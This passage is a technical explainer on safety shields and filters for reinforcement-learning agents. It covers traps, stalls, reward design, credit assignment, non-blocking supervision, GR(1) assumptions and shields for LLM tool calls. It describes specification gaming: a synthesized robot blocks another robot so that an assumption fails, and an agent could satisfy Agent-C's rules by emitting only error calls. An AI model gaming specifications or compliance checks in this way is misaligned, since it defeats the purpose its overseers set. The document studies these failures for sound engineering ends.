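All three replacements keep the robot in W, so they are equally safe. Minimal interference doesn't favour any of them, because it determines when a shield may intervene but not which action it should substitute. The construction by Alshiekh and colleagues uses an "arbitrary but fixed" safe action. In the more recent description by Heck and colleagues, the replacement is likewise one of the allowed actions. If a programmer happens to list back before advance, the shield is still correct but prevents every delivery.

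Choosing the replacement at random would break the loop. But if the shield picks advance, back and turn with equal probability, the robot is again as likely to enter Alcove as to reach Goal, and makes one delivery on average before it gets trapped. Georgescu and colleagues allow the shield to choose at random or to follow an ordering of the actions, for example by the agent's estimates of their value. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent submit a ranked list of actions and the shield take the first safe one. This helps if the agent ranks advance second, after push, but the robot still loops if the agent ranks back second.

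In continuous spaces, a shield can choose the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot navigating around obstacles. One of their agents was a trained policy whose distance sensor they had removed so that it would often drive into things.

| Shield for the agent without a distance sensor | Reached the target | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 78% |
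| Collision rules only | 40% | 0% |
| Collision rules and a rule against repetition | 47% | 1% |
| Both, choosing the closest safe action | 69% | 1% |

With the collision rules alone, the agent stopped crashing but reached its target in only 40% of runs. In many of the other runs, the robot moved back and forth until time ran out. Choosing the closest safe action raised the success rate from 47% to 69% under the same set of rules. The two fully trained agents succeeded in 87% to 92% of runs with every version of the shield. The choice of replacement action matters most when the shield intervenes often. The remaining collisions occurred because the robot's sensors did not cover all directions.

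Choosing the closest safe action can also bring a robot to a standstill. Suppose a controller steers straight for a goal behind a round obstacle. A safety filter, as a shield is usually called in control engineering, typically changes the command as little as safety allows. In effect, it removes the part of the motion that would take the robot into the obstacle. If the robot reaches the point on the obstacle's edge directly across from the goal, the whole commanded motion is into the obstacle, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stops.

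Control engineers call such a point an undesired equilibrium. In a simulation in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), the robot started from different positions on a circle around one such obstacle. From some positions it stopped at the obstacle's edge, and from the others it reached the goal. The equilibrium was stable, so a small disturbance would not have freed the robot. After the researchers trained the controller together with the filter, the robot reached the goal in every run. An equilibrium apparently remained at the edge, but it was now unstable. The paper reports that a single unstable equilibrium is the best possible result for linear controllers with such a filter.

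*Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* describes the problem as a limitation of all safety filters that don't plan ahead. The usual remedy is a separate navigation layer that steers the robot away from places where it would get stuck. These robots stall because the controller keeps commanding the same forbidden motion and the filter keeps returning the same output. They could safely move sideways, so they are not in a deadlock by the definition used here.

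### When the environment blocks the way

An agent can also fail to finish its task because of something it can't control. Suppose someone installs a door between Corridor and Goal, and the robot stays in Corridor whenever it tries to advance while the door is shut. If the door never opens, the robot never delivers, whatever it or its shield does. The robot is not in a trap like Alcove, because it could deliver as soon as the door opened. It is not stalling either, because no other action would get it to Goal.

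Georgescu and colleagues found this problem in their mine-pump example when they added a liveness goal. The pump has to clear high water eventually, but it must stay off when methane is present, because of the danger of an explosion. If the methane never goes away, the pump can never run. The software that checks whether a controller can meet the specification reported that none could. The researchers therefore added an assumption about the mine:

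GF(¬methane ∧ X ¬methane).

The assumption is that, infinitely often, the mine is free of methane for two steps in a row, which gives the pump time to clear the water. A controller can meet the specification under this assumption.

The assumption is also a liveness property, but of the environment, so no finite observation can show that it is false. If it is false, the pump stays off, the water stays high, and the shield never detects anything wrong.

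| Failure | Cause | Does the safety proof rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | The shield blocks every action | Yes, as long as the proof's assumptions hold |
| Trap | The agent enters safe states from which no path leads to the goal | No |
| Stall | The agent stays in one safe state although it could still reach the goal | Only where staying there would eventually violate the safety specification |
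| Loop caused by the shield | The shield keeps replacing a blocked action with one that leads back | No |
| Blocked environment | The environment never lets the agent through | No, and no choice of action would help |

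## Does the task reward get a shielded agent to its goal?

A safety shield permits stalls and traps, but a reinforcement learning agent also has a task reward, which engineers rely on for everything the shield does not enforce. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. The shield enforces rules that engineers can write down in advance, such as stopping at red lights and keeping to the speed limit, while the learning algorithm handles preferences that are harder to specify, such as arriving quickly but driving smoothly.

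For the delivery robot, the shield enforces G ¬Crash and the reward has to bring about GF Goal. That works only if endless delivery has a higher return than any other safe behaviour and the robot learns this behaviour in training.

### How large the reward has to be

Suppose that the actions go and advance each cost 1, reaching Goal earns R, and everything else, including waiting and returning, is free. Write g for the discount factor. A robot that delivers without a pause pays 1 at the first step, receives R − 1 at the second and gets nothing at the third, which takes it back to Dock. The value V of doing this forever satisfies V = −1 + g(R − 1) + g³V, so

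V = (−1 + g(R − 1)) / (1 − g³).

Waiting forever is worth 0, so delivering is better only if R is greater than 1 + 1/g, which is 2.11 for g = 0.9 and 3 for g = 0.5. With R = 2.5, the rewards from each delivery add up to 0.5 before discounting. A robot with g = 0.9 does best by delivering forever, but a robot with g = 0.5 does best by never leaving Dock, because it would lose 1 immediately and gain 1.5 one step later, which is discounted to 0.75.

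The safety shield doesn't alter this comparison. It removes only push, and neither waiting nor delivering uses push.

The threshold grows quickly with distance. If reaching Goal takes k moves that cost 1 each, R must exceed 1 + 1/g + 1/g² + … + 1/gᵏ⁻¹. For 20 moves at g = 0.9 this is about 65, although the moves cost only 20 in total. Designers have to set such numbers correctly by hand unless they derive the reward from a formula such as GF Goal.

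The designers can avoid the threshold by removing the penalty for movement. Waiting then only postpones the reward, so any positive R is enough. Penalizing waiting instead is riskier. Suppose R = 1, g = 0.9, and each wait at Dock carries a penalty of 0.5. Waiting there forever is then worth −5, and delivering forever is worth about −3.7. But if the robot drives into Alcove, where waiting has no penalty, it incurs only the penalty of 1 for leaving Dock, so its best policy is to enter this trap at once.

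A fixed penalty on every step doesn't affect whether waiting or delivering has the higher value, because both go on forever and incur it equally. But it can make an unshielded robot prefer to crash, because the penalties stop when the run ends. With a penalty of 0.5 per step, R = 2 and g = 0.9, driving into Corridor and pushing is worth −1.95, compared with −5 for waiting and about −5.4 for delivering. If a shield blocks push, the best remaining policy is to wait, so the robot learns to stall instead of crash, but still doesn't learn to deliver.

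### What the convergence proof promises

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that a shield doesn't prevent a learning algorithm from converging. The shield and the original MDP together form another MDP, in which each action has whatever effect the shield allows, so any algorithm that converges on MDPs in general converges on this one.

The argument holds only if the learner has access to the shield's internal state. In the water tank, for example, the effect of proposing to close the valve depends on how long the valve has been open, which the learner can't tell from the water level. The shield must also choose its replacement actions by a rule that stays the same throughout training, because otherwise the learner's environment would keep changing.

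*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) assumes a perfect filter, the equivalent of a maximally permissive shield. It shows that the best policy an agent can learn behind this filter earns as much reward as the best policy that never violates safety, as long as the same filter stays in place when the policy runs. The filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so every safe policy remains available. It replaces every other action with a safe one, so the agent can do only what some safe policy could do.

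This guarantee covers the return but not whether the robot finishes its task. With R = 2 and g = 0.9, the safe policy with the highest return is to wait at Dock forever. An algorithm that converges as guaranteed will therefore teach the robot to wait, and its learning curve will show that it has reached the optimum.

Convergence also depends on enough exploration. Standard proofs for simple learning algorithms require the agent to try every action in every state again and again. A robot that explores at random enters Alcove after one delivery on average, and can then learn nothing more about the other states. Its designers therefore have to restart it at Dock regularly during training, which is easy in a simulator but may have to be done by a person if the robot is real.

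Oh and colleagues tested their result on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a public collection of simulated robot tasks. In one, a car drives to a goal between pillars, and in the other it circles as fast as possible inside a square wall. They trained each method five times. A filter that simulated the consequences of each proposed action prevented every violation, and the final returns matched or exceeded those of agents trained without a filter. In the circling task, the filtered agent learned substantially faster.

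The experiments are consistent with the theorem, but the rewards in both tasks discourage stalling. One task rewards the car for getting closer to the goal, and the other for moving quickly along the circle. The filter does not require progress. It accepts an action if a fallback controller could still bring the car to a safe state afterwards, and a stopped car is in a safe state.

### Who gets the credit for a replaced action?

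If the shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions, the agent always learns about the action it chose. If the shield replaces actions after the choice, the designers have to decide which action the result should count for. Suppose the robot proposes push in Corridor and the shield substitutes back or advance. The robot learns by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state. With R = 5 and g = 0.9, the correct values in Corridor are 11.8 for advance and 8.6 for back. The estimate for push depends on the rule for assigning credit:

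| Rule | Estimate for push if the shield substitutes back | Estimate for push if the shield substitutes advance |
|---|---|---|
| Push gets the reward received | 8.6 | 11.8 |
| Push gets the reward received, minus a penalty of 10 | −1.4 | 1.8 |
| Only the executed action gets credit | Unchanged from the start | Unchanged from the start |

Under the first rule, the robot learns what happens when it proposes push with the shield in place. If the shield replaces push with back, the robot learns that advance is better, so training can remove the endless loop that a fixed policy would get into. If the shield replaces push with advance, the two proposals are equally good, and the trained robot may keep proposing push, which is harmless as long as the shield is there.

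The penalty breaks the tie, so the robot learns to choose advance itself.

If only the executed action is credited, its estimate is accurate, but the robot learns nothing about push. This can be a problem if the designers start all estimates at a high value, which is a common way to encourage exploration. If they start at 20, the estimates for the other actions fall as the robot tries them, but the one for push stays at 20. The robot then proposes push every time it enters Corridor. Going to Corridor also looks better than waiting, because its estimated value is 20. If the shield always replaces push with back, the robot travels between Dock and Corridor forever and loses 1 on each trip. This doesn't happen if the learner compares only permitted actions.

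The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that the part of the agent that estimates values should learn from the executed action, not only from the proposed one. Experimental results are mixed. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared the rules on a simulated quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, using five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. The penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Crediting the executed action helped when the shield chose the closest safe action, but lowered the reward when the shield chose a random one.

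Krasowski and colleagues suggest that a random replacement is often an action the current policy would hardly ever choose. On-policy algorithms handle such data badly because they assume that all their data come from the current policy. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible, and crediting the executed action only with algorithms that can learn from another policy's behaviour.

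However, the quadrotor's task was to hover at a fixed, safe point, so this experiment could not show whether a penalty makes an agent too cautious to travel.

### When a penalty keeps the agent at home

In principle, the best policy can avoid every penalty for interventions, because a robot that knows which actions the shield will block can propose the substitute itself. On the original map, the robot chooses advance instead of push, and the threshold for R does not change.

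But an agent can't always avoid interventions. Suppose the robot's steering is faulty, so that one attempt in ten to advance comes out as push. The shield always substitutes advance, and the robot reaches Goal safely every time. With a penalty p for each intervention, each delivery now costs an extra 0.1p on average at the second step, and the threshold becomes

R > 1 + 1/g + 0.1p.

For g = 0.9 and p = 100, R must exceed 12.1. With R = 10, the robot's best policy is to stay at Dock, even though the shield has made the trip completely safe. Without the penalty, delivering forever would be worth about 26. An agent that can't fully observe its surroundings is in a similar position, because it can't predict which proposals the shield will block.

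Some penalties apply even when the agent proposes only permitted actions. Krasowski and colleagues note that, when shields give the agent a list of permitted actions, researchers have tied the penalty to how much the shield narrows the choice. On the robot's map, the shield removes an action only in Corridor, which is also the only way to Goal. A penalty of p there would therefore apply to every delivery and raise the threshold by p.

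*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents that learned to play a game behind a shield and lost 100 points for each blocked action. They learned better than agents behind the same kind of shield without this penalty, so a large penalty need not do harm.

Alshiekh and colleagues had mixed results in two grid worlds, where a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. In a 9×9 world with bombs, a shielded agent with penalties reached the maximum reward. In a 15×9 world with another robot circling the centre, every agent with penalties settled on a path worse than the best one. The only agent to find the best path had no penalties and submitted a ranked list of three actions at each step. An agent without penalties that submitted a single action also missed the best path, so the penalty was not the only cause.

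### Why the shield has to stay on

None of the rules for assigning credit makes it safe to remove the shield after training. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that if a blocked action gets the reward of its replacement, the final policy is likely to include blocked actions. Penalizing blocked actions makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. An agent that chooses from a list of permitted actions gets no evidence about the blocked ones.

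In the game from *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the shielded agents outperformed the unshielded ones while the shield was in place. After it was removed, the agents that had trained with the shield but without feedback about blocked actions earned less reward than the unshielded agents and broke the safety rules more often.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023), Carr, Jansen and colleagues studied what happens when training continues after the shield is removed. Their agents, which could observe only part of their surroundings, each trained for 5,000 episodes (separate attempts at the task) in each of six grid worlds. Some had a shield for only the first 1,000 episodes. The researchers switched it off suddenly for one group, and for another they applied it with a probability that they gradually reduced to zero.

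| Shield | Average violations during training | Average violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

Unlike the agents in the game, the agents that lost their shield suddenly still did better than those that never had one. After losing it, they had thousands of episodes in which to learn from their violations. Fading the shield out worked far better than removing it suddenly, but only the permanent shield prevented every violation.

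Another reason to keep the shield is that a robot can come to depend on it to do the task. If a robot has learned to propose the action push because the shield replaces it with advance, then removing the shield makes the robot crash and stop making deliveries.

### When shielding speeds up learning

Although a safety shield doesn't aim at the goal, it often helps an agent learn to reach it. Suppose that R = 10, that a crash costs an unshielded robot 100, and that the robot still chooses at random in Corridor. If we count only the first two steps at g = 0.9, leaving Dock is worth

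−1 + 0.9 × (9 − 100)/4 ≈ −21.5.

With the shield, the robot chooses among three actions and never crashes, so the same calculation gives −1 + 0.9 × 9/3 = 1.7. Its early experience therefore favors leaving Dock. Without the shield, early experience favors staying there, and the robot may stop exploring before it learns how to deliver safely.

Carr and colleagues observed a policy of this kind in a world called Avoid, where the agent has to get past a moving robot to reach a goal. An unshielded agent settled in a corner that the robot couldn't reach and never moved towards the goal. It earned −100 on average, while the best policy would have earned 991. A shield that only prevented collisions would have allowed this behaviour, because the agent was safe in the corner.

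Shields helped more when they had to intervene more often. In a world called Obstacle, an unshielded agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, a random agent reached the goal after about 47 steps, so even an untrained agent collected rewards it could learn from. In Evade, another world with a moving opponent, a random agent reached the goal in about 1% of attempts without the shield and 8% with it. Training with the shield brought little improvement there, because the shield rarely restricted the agent's choice and the actions it blocked would seldom have led to a collision.

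These shields prevented collisions, but they also blocked actions that would have made the goal unreachable, so some of the improvement may be due to this and not to safety. When the agents could see everything, the basic algorithm quickly learned the best policy in all six worlds, even without a shield. Extra rewards for progress towards the goal also sped up early learning, but they could lower the final performance and seemed to lead unshielded agents to take risks.

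In the earlier experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents usually learned faster too. A simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block, with a reward for every step in the right direction. The shielded car never crashed and improved faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank experiment, all agents found the most energy-efficient policy, but the shielded ones found it significantly faster. Shielding made no difference to the score in Seaquest.

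Part of the faster learning in the grid worlds came from extra updates rather than from avoiding danger. When the shield rejected a proposed action, the agent could update its estimates for both that action and its replacement. An agent that proposed a ranked list of three actions could make up to four updates in a single step, compared with one for an unshielded agent.

Pranger and Könighofer trained agents in two small grid worlds for *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, with five runs for each setting. In the world with lava, the agent slipped north or south with probability 0.1 on certain tiles. It earned 1 at the goal and lost 1 if it slid into the lava. One shield blocked actions with a risk above 1%, and another blocked those with a risk above 0.1%. Both kept the agent some distance from the lava and led to a high reward early in training, with only a few violations.

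The other world contained a patrolling opponent. The agent earned 1 at the goal, lost 1 if the opponent caught it and lost 0.01 at every step. With a shield that allowed no risk, the agent soon learned to reach the goal. Without a shield, it never learned to avoid the opponent, and its reward stayed low. In this world the task ends at the goal, so the penalty per step does give the agent a reason to reach the goal rather than wait. At a discount factor of 0.99, for example, an agent that waited forever would lose 1 in total, as much as if the opponent had caught it.

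### How often shielded agents finish

A rising learning curve may not show how many attempts succeed, especially if the agent earns rewards before reaching the goal. Kim and colleagues counted successes and collisions separately. They trained their navigation agents without a shield and added one only for the tests, so the agents could not learn from the reward how to adapt to the shield's interventions.

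With the collision rules alone, the robot without a distance sensor stopped crashing but still missed its target in most runs. Agents taken from an intermediate stage of training needed less help. Two of these reached the target in 77% and 85% of runs without a shield, and in 76% and 85% with the collision rules. With the full shield, which also discouraged repetition and chose the closest safe action, the rates were 80% and 87%. These differences are within the variation between runs.

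The same researchers saw a much larger improvement in a simulation where four agents had to cross to opposite sides of a map without getting too close to one another. The agents had learned to head for their targets but not to avoid collisions. Four models trained this way succeeded in 53% to 66% of runs without a shield and 93% to 97% with one, and no shielded run had a collision.

The difference probably arises because the obstacles in the crossing task were other agents. After the shield prevented a collision, they soon moved out of the way, and each agent could continue towards its target. A robot in front of a fixed obstacle has to find its own way around it.

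### Rules for language-model agents

Engineers now place similar controls around agents built on large language models, which act by calling software tools. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of these calls. One rule requires a customer-service agent to verify a customer's identity before it opens an order. Agent-C checks each proposed call against the rules and the calls made so far. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate another.

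The researchers tested it on τ-bench, a benchmark with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of tasks in which the agent obeyed every rule rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share it also completed rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. With GPT-5, these shares rose from 83.7% to 100% and from 66.1% to 70.6%.

These results don't show that the agents finished more tasks. A task that an unrestricted agent completed by breaking a rule counts as a failure in the second measure. If Agent-C leads the agent to complete the same task within the rules, the measure rises but the number of finished tasks does not. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by separately counting overall success, success within the rules, and success that breaks them.

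Enforcement can help an agent finish more tasks when a forbidden call would also have made the task impossible. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports this effect on a benchmark that scores agents by the final state of the system. Some of the blocked calls would have corrupted that state without any visible error, and the agent could not have recovered. The delivery robot's equivalent would be an action that both broke a safety rule and led into Alcove.

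Other guards can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In the retail tests by Kamath and colleagues, the smaller model Qwen3-32B completed 25.5% of tasks within the rules without restrictions, 53.3% with Agent-C, and only 9.6% with DynaGuard, which uses another language model to judge each call.

With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the rules in every task but left about a quarter of the tasks unfinished. If the model fails to produce a permitted call within a fixed number of attempts, Agent-C issues an error call. This call changes nothing and breaks no rule, so an agent that produced only error calls would comply perfectly without ever helping a customer.

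## Can a shield keep the goal within reach, and is that enough?

The turn into Alcove is the only irreversible way for the delivery robot to get stuck, so a shield can block the turn action without interfering more than it must. Engineers find such actions by computing the winning region for both of the owner's requirements together, G ¬Crash and GF Goal. The shield then blocks every action that could lead out of this region, just as a safety shield blocks every action that could lead out of W.

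### Computing the region

For any set of states Z, let Pre(Z) be the set of states in which the agent has an action whose every possible outcome lies in Z. The winning region for both requirements is

B = νY. μZ. W ∩ ((Goal ∩ Pre(Y)) ∪ Pre(Z)).

The symbols ν and μ come from the μ-calculus, a logic for computing with sets of states, which *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) uses for a related problem. They stand for two nested searches. The outer search (ν) starts with Y = W, replaces Y with the result of the inner search, and repeats this until Y stops changing. The inner search (μ) starts with the empty set and adds safe states from which the agent can force a visit to Goal, until there are none left to add. A visit counts only if the agent can go on from Goal to a state in Y.

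On the robot's map, the computation takes two rounds:

1. Y is {Dock, Corridor, Goal, Alcove}. The inner search begins with Goal, because return leads to Dock, which is in Y. It adds Corridor, from which advance leads to Goal, and then Dock, from which go leads to Corridor. It never adds Alcove, whose only action leads back to Alcove.
2. Y is {Dock, Corridor, Goal}. From Goal, return still leads to a state in Y, so the inner search finds the same three states and the computation ends.

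The outer search matters when the robot can reach Goal but can't keep coming back to it. Suppose the return action led to Alcove instead of Dock. The first round would give the same three states, because Alcove is in W. In the second round, no action from Goal would lead into Y, so the inner search would have no starting state and B would be empty. The robot could make one delivery on this map, but not endless deliveries.

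With the original map, the shield now blocks turn as well as push, so the robot can no longer trap itself. But it can still wait at Dock forever without leaving B.

The computation produces information that would rule this out. The inner search adds Goal first, Corridor second and Dock third, and this order gives each state's distance from Goal. A robot that always moves to a state closer to Goal will reach it. These distances are the measure of progress needed to prove liveness, but the shield discards them and uses only the set B.

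### Non-blocking supervision

Control engineers have worked with a similar requirement since the 1980s. In supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded, a supervisor disables some events in a machine so that the remaining behaviour meets a specification. It can't disable uncontrollable events, such as sensor signals. Engineers also mark the states that matter to them, such as those in which a job is complete. A supervisor is non-blocking if the supervised machine can still get to a marked state from every state it can reach.

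If the engineers mark Goal, the most permissive supervisor that is safe and non-blocking disables only push and turn. It permits the same actions as the shield for B.

A most permissive supervisor exists here because non-blocking behaviours can be combined. If two supervisors each keep a path to Goal open at every point, so does a supervisor that allows every behaviour either of them allows. Supervisors that guarantee endless delivery can't be combined this way, because a supervisor that allows every finite wait also allows an endless one. Majumdar and Schmuck (2020), in *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game*, note that a unique maximal solution exists for processes that terminate, but not in general for those that run forever.

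Non-blocking is a weaker requirement than liveness. As *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017) explains, a non-blocking system can reach a marked state, while a live system will return to one infinitely often. Non-blocking isn't a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because it is not a condition on single traces. A robot that waits at Dock forever produces the same trace in a non-blocking system, where go is always available, as in a blocking one, where its motor is dead. Logicians write non-blocking as AG EF Goal, which means that at every point of every run, some continuation reaches Goal.

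The continuation may also depend on luck. In the variant of the map where turn leads to a lobby, a non-blocking supervisor permits turn because the lobby door might open, while a shield for GF Goal blocks it because the door might stay shut forever.

Moor (2017), in *Supervisory Control of Non-Terminating Processes*, examines what engineers must assume to conclude that a system that can reach its goal will reach it. One of his examples is a machine that feeds workpieces from a stack of two. A supervisor controls when the stack is reloaded, and the machine needs occasional maintenance, which is possible only when the stack is empty. The stack can always become empty, since the supervisor can stop reloading at any moment. But if the supervisor allows a reload after every feed, the stack never empties. Moor's remedy is to allow a reload only immediately after the stack has become empty. This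 guarantees maintenance but also forbids many harmless reloads. Moor says that without such a restriction, the system keeps a "persistent option" to switch to a stricter controller that enforces the goal.

If the machine has to help reach a marked state, engineers must also assume that the machine and the supervisor cooperate. Otherwise the machine may keep preparing for an event the supervisor has disabled, while the supervisor waits for a different one.

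Marking several states can weaken the guarantee further. *Extended Liveness Capabilities For Synthesis In CIF* (Beijloos, 2025) describes a case from Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency for roads and waterways. Its engineers were computing a supervisor for a waterway lock and had marked both "gate open" and "gate closed". They then added a safety rule to keep the gates at the two ends from being open at the same time. The new supervisor was safe and non-blocking, but it let the lock reach states from which a gate could no longer be opened or closed. Non-blocking requires only that some marked state stay reachable, and one always did. Similarly, if the robot's designers marked Alcove as a parking place in addition to Goal, a non-blocking supervisor would permit turn.

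Beijloos solved the problem by letting engineers list several conditions, each of which must stay reachable from every state the system can enter. Version 10.0 of CIF, the modelling language that Rijkswaterstaat uses, includes this feature. If the conditions are incompatible with the safety rules, the engineers get no supervisor, so they discover the conflict before they build the lock. The feature guarantees that it stays possible for a gate to open, but it doesn't guarantee that the gate will open.

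### Shields that rely on the environment

Many goals are out of reach unless the environment helps, so a shield for them needs an explicit assumption about it. Engineers often write such specifications in GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". This is a class of LTL formulas of the form

(start ∧ G steps ∧ GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (start′ ∧ G steps′ ∧ GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ).

The left side contains the assumptions about the environment, and the right side contains the guarantees the system must provide. Each side has a condition on the initial state, rules for single steps, and a list of things that must happen infinitely often. An assumption of the form GF p is called a fairness assumption. GR(1) is popular because computing a winning region takes polynomial time, while for full LTL it can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

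Georgescu and colleagues build a shield from the winning region of a GR(1) specification. They show that if the environment satisfies the assumptions, the shield can always permit some action and the single-step rules always hold. The shield replaces an action only if the action would break one of these rules or lead out of the winning region. Every goal qᵢ therefore stays achievable from every state the agent visits, but the researchers say explicitly that the shield does not make the agent achieve it. In their title, they call such shields "liveness-preserving", a term that other researchers use for shields that leave an agent's own progress intact.

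In their mine-pump example, the liveness goal is that high water always eventually clears. In the specification, a flag goes up whenever the water is high, and the goal is written as GF ¬flag. The goal is achievable only under the fairness assumption that methane always eventually clears for two steps in a row. Two steps are enough because the specification also assumes that high water clears once the pump has run for two consecutive steps.

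The plausibility of a fairness assumption depends on the environment. In the researchers' simulation, methane disperses with probability 1/4 at each step, and once it has gone, it stays away for another step with probability 5/6. Methane-free gaps of two steps therefore keep occurring with probability 1. No finite record from a real mine can refute the assumption, so the researchers suggest a warning if no such gap has occurred for a long time, but they don't treat this as a violation.

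A fairness assumption can also create a loophole. A GR(1) specification is an implication, so the system satisfies it if the assumptions are false, even if the system made them false. Majumdar and colleagues demonstrate this with two robots in a maze of six cells. One robot must repeatedly visit two corners. It can do so only if the other robot keeps moving out of the way, so the specification assumes that the other robot keeps visiting the remaining two corners. A standard software tool produced a strategy in which the first robot drives to one of the other robot's corners and stays there. The other robot can then no longer visit that corner, which makes the assumption false, so the first robot meets its specification without continuing to visit its own two corners.

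For a shield, the loophole could reintroduce traps. If one robot wedged itself permanently in the other's way, neither could ever finish, but the state would still belong to the winning region. Majumdar and colleagues close the loophole by requiring that the environment always remain able to fulfil its assumptions, which is the non-blocking requirement applied to the environment. Their algorithm uses four nested fixed points instead of the usual three, but its running time grows at the same rate. The mine pump doesn't have this problem, because running the pump has no effect on the methane.

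### What happens when an assumption fails

Georgescu and colleagues mainly tested what happens when the environment violates an assumption about single steps. Their specification for the mine pump requires the pump to run after high water and to stay off after methane. It assumes that the two never occur together, which was true during training. In deployment, they sometimes occurred together, and the rules then required the pump to run and stay off at the same time.

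When an assumption is violated, the adaptive shield repairs the specification. It removes or weakens that assumption and checks whether the system can still meet its guarantees. If not, it weakens the guarantees too. It then computes a new shield. In the mine, it dropped the assumption and limited the high-water rule to times when there is no methane.

The researchers trained deep Q-networks, which combine Q-learning with a neural network, ten times for each version. The reward depended on electricity prices, the cost of switching the pump and a penalty for high water. An episode counted as a success if the agent obeyed the methane rule and the repaired water rule throughout.

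| Agent | Success in training | Success in deployment | Average reward in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.00 | 0.00 | −672 |
| Fixed shield with both original rules | 1.00 | 0.00 | −747 |
| Adaptive shield | 1.00 | 1.00 | −765 |
| Fixed controller with the repaired rules, no learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1,018 |

The fixed shield let the agent's chosen action through whenever the shield's rules conflicted. These conflicts took up only about 1% of the time, but every episode included one in which the agent ran the pump despite the methane. The adaptive shield prevented this with little loss of reward. The controller without learning also obeyed the rules but received much less reward, because it followed one fixed strategy instead of choosing moments when pumping would reduce it little.

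These success rates concern only the two safety rules. They don't show how often the water cleared, or whether it always did.

The second test used the game Seaquest, with a submarine that must never run out of oxygen and should keep rescuing divers at depths of 24, 44, 68 and 92. The submarine moves 4 units of depth per step and can carry 64 units of oxygen. At the specification's assumed rate of one unit of oxygen per step, a return trip to the deepest divers takes 46 steps and uses 46 units of oxygen. In deployment, the rate doubled once the oxygen level had fallen to 48, and the specification treats such a change as permanent. From then on, a return trip to depth 68 would need 68 units and one to depth 92 would need 92, both more than the submarine can carry.

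The repair therefore deleted the goals of rescuing divers at the two greatest depths. The remaining goals were achievable again only because the specification no longer included the deleted ones. To an owner who cares about those divers, the log entry recording the deletion matters more than whether the new specification can be satisfied.

The researchers again measured only safety, here the share of episodes in which the submarine never ran out of oxygen. They didn't count rescues toward success, reasoning that the shield cannot enforce them. During training, the submarine stayed safe in 19% of episodes without a shield and 100% with any of the shields. In deployment, the share fell to 0% with the fixed shield and stayed at 100% with the adaptive one. But the average reward of agents with the adaptive shield fell from 225 in training to 59 in deployment. The researchers suggest that the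 faster loss of oxygen left less time to earn rewards, and that the agents may have memorized a route that no longer worked.

### When random choices are enough

An agent does reach a goal that stays reachable if its choices are random enough. Suppose the environment is an MDP with finitely many states, and the shield keeps the agent in a region with n states. From each of these states, some sequence of permitted actions can lead to Goal. Suppose also that the agent always chooses each permitted action with probability at least e > 0, and let p be the smallest nonzero transition probability in the MDP.

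From any state in the region, the shortest route to Goal takes at most n steps. The agent follows this route by chance with probability at least (ep)ⁿ. The probability of missing Goal throughout k successive periods of n steps is therefore at most

(1 − (ep)ⁿ)ᵏ,

which approaches 0 as k grows. So the agent reaches Goal with probability 1. Since the same reasoning applies after every visit, it returns infinitely often with probability 1.

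Behind the safety shield, a robot that chooses uniformly among its permitted actions is certain to end up in Alcove. The shield for B blocks turn, and behind it the same robot keeps delivering forever with probability 1. It takes 6 steps on average to get from Dock to Goal and one more to return. Its designers also no longer have to rescue it from Alcove during training.

A deterministic policy has no such guarantee. If the trained robot always takes the action with the highest estimated value, and that action is wait, it stays at Dock forever. Engineers often reduce random exploration during training and switch it off afterwards, which removes the condition the proof depends on.

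The robot may never reach its goal even if every choice always has positive probability, because that probability can shrink too quickly. Suppose the robot chooses go with probability 1/4 at its first step, 1/8 at its second, 1/16 at its third, and so on. The probability that it ever leaves Dock is at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2.

A guarantee with probability 1 also says nothing about how long a delivery takes. Let the robot choose go at Dock and advance in Corridor with probability e each, and otherwise wait or go back. Write D and C for the expected number of steps to Goal from Dock and Corridor. Then

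D = 1 + eC + (1 − e)D and C = 1 + (1 − e)D,

which gives D = 1/e² + 1/e. For e = 0.5, this is 6 steps. For e = 0.01, it is 10,100. Georgescu and colleagues' mine-pump agents still chose at random in 5% of steps at the end of their exploration schedule. A robot that did the same but otherwise preferred wait and back would choose go and advance with probability 0.025 each, and would need 1,640 steps to reach Goal.

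The delay grows exponentially with the length of the route if mistakes send the robot back to the start. With a route of 20 moves and e = 0.5, the robot would need about 2.1 million steps on average. Random choice closes the liveness gap in theory, but in practice the agent still has to learn the route.

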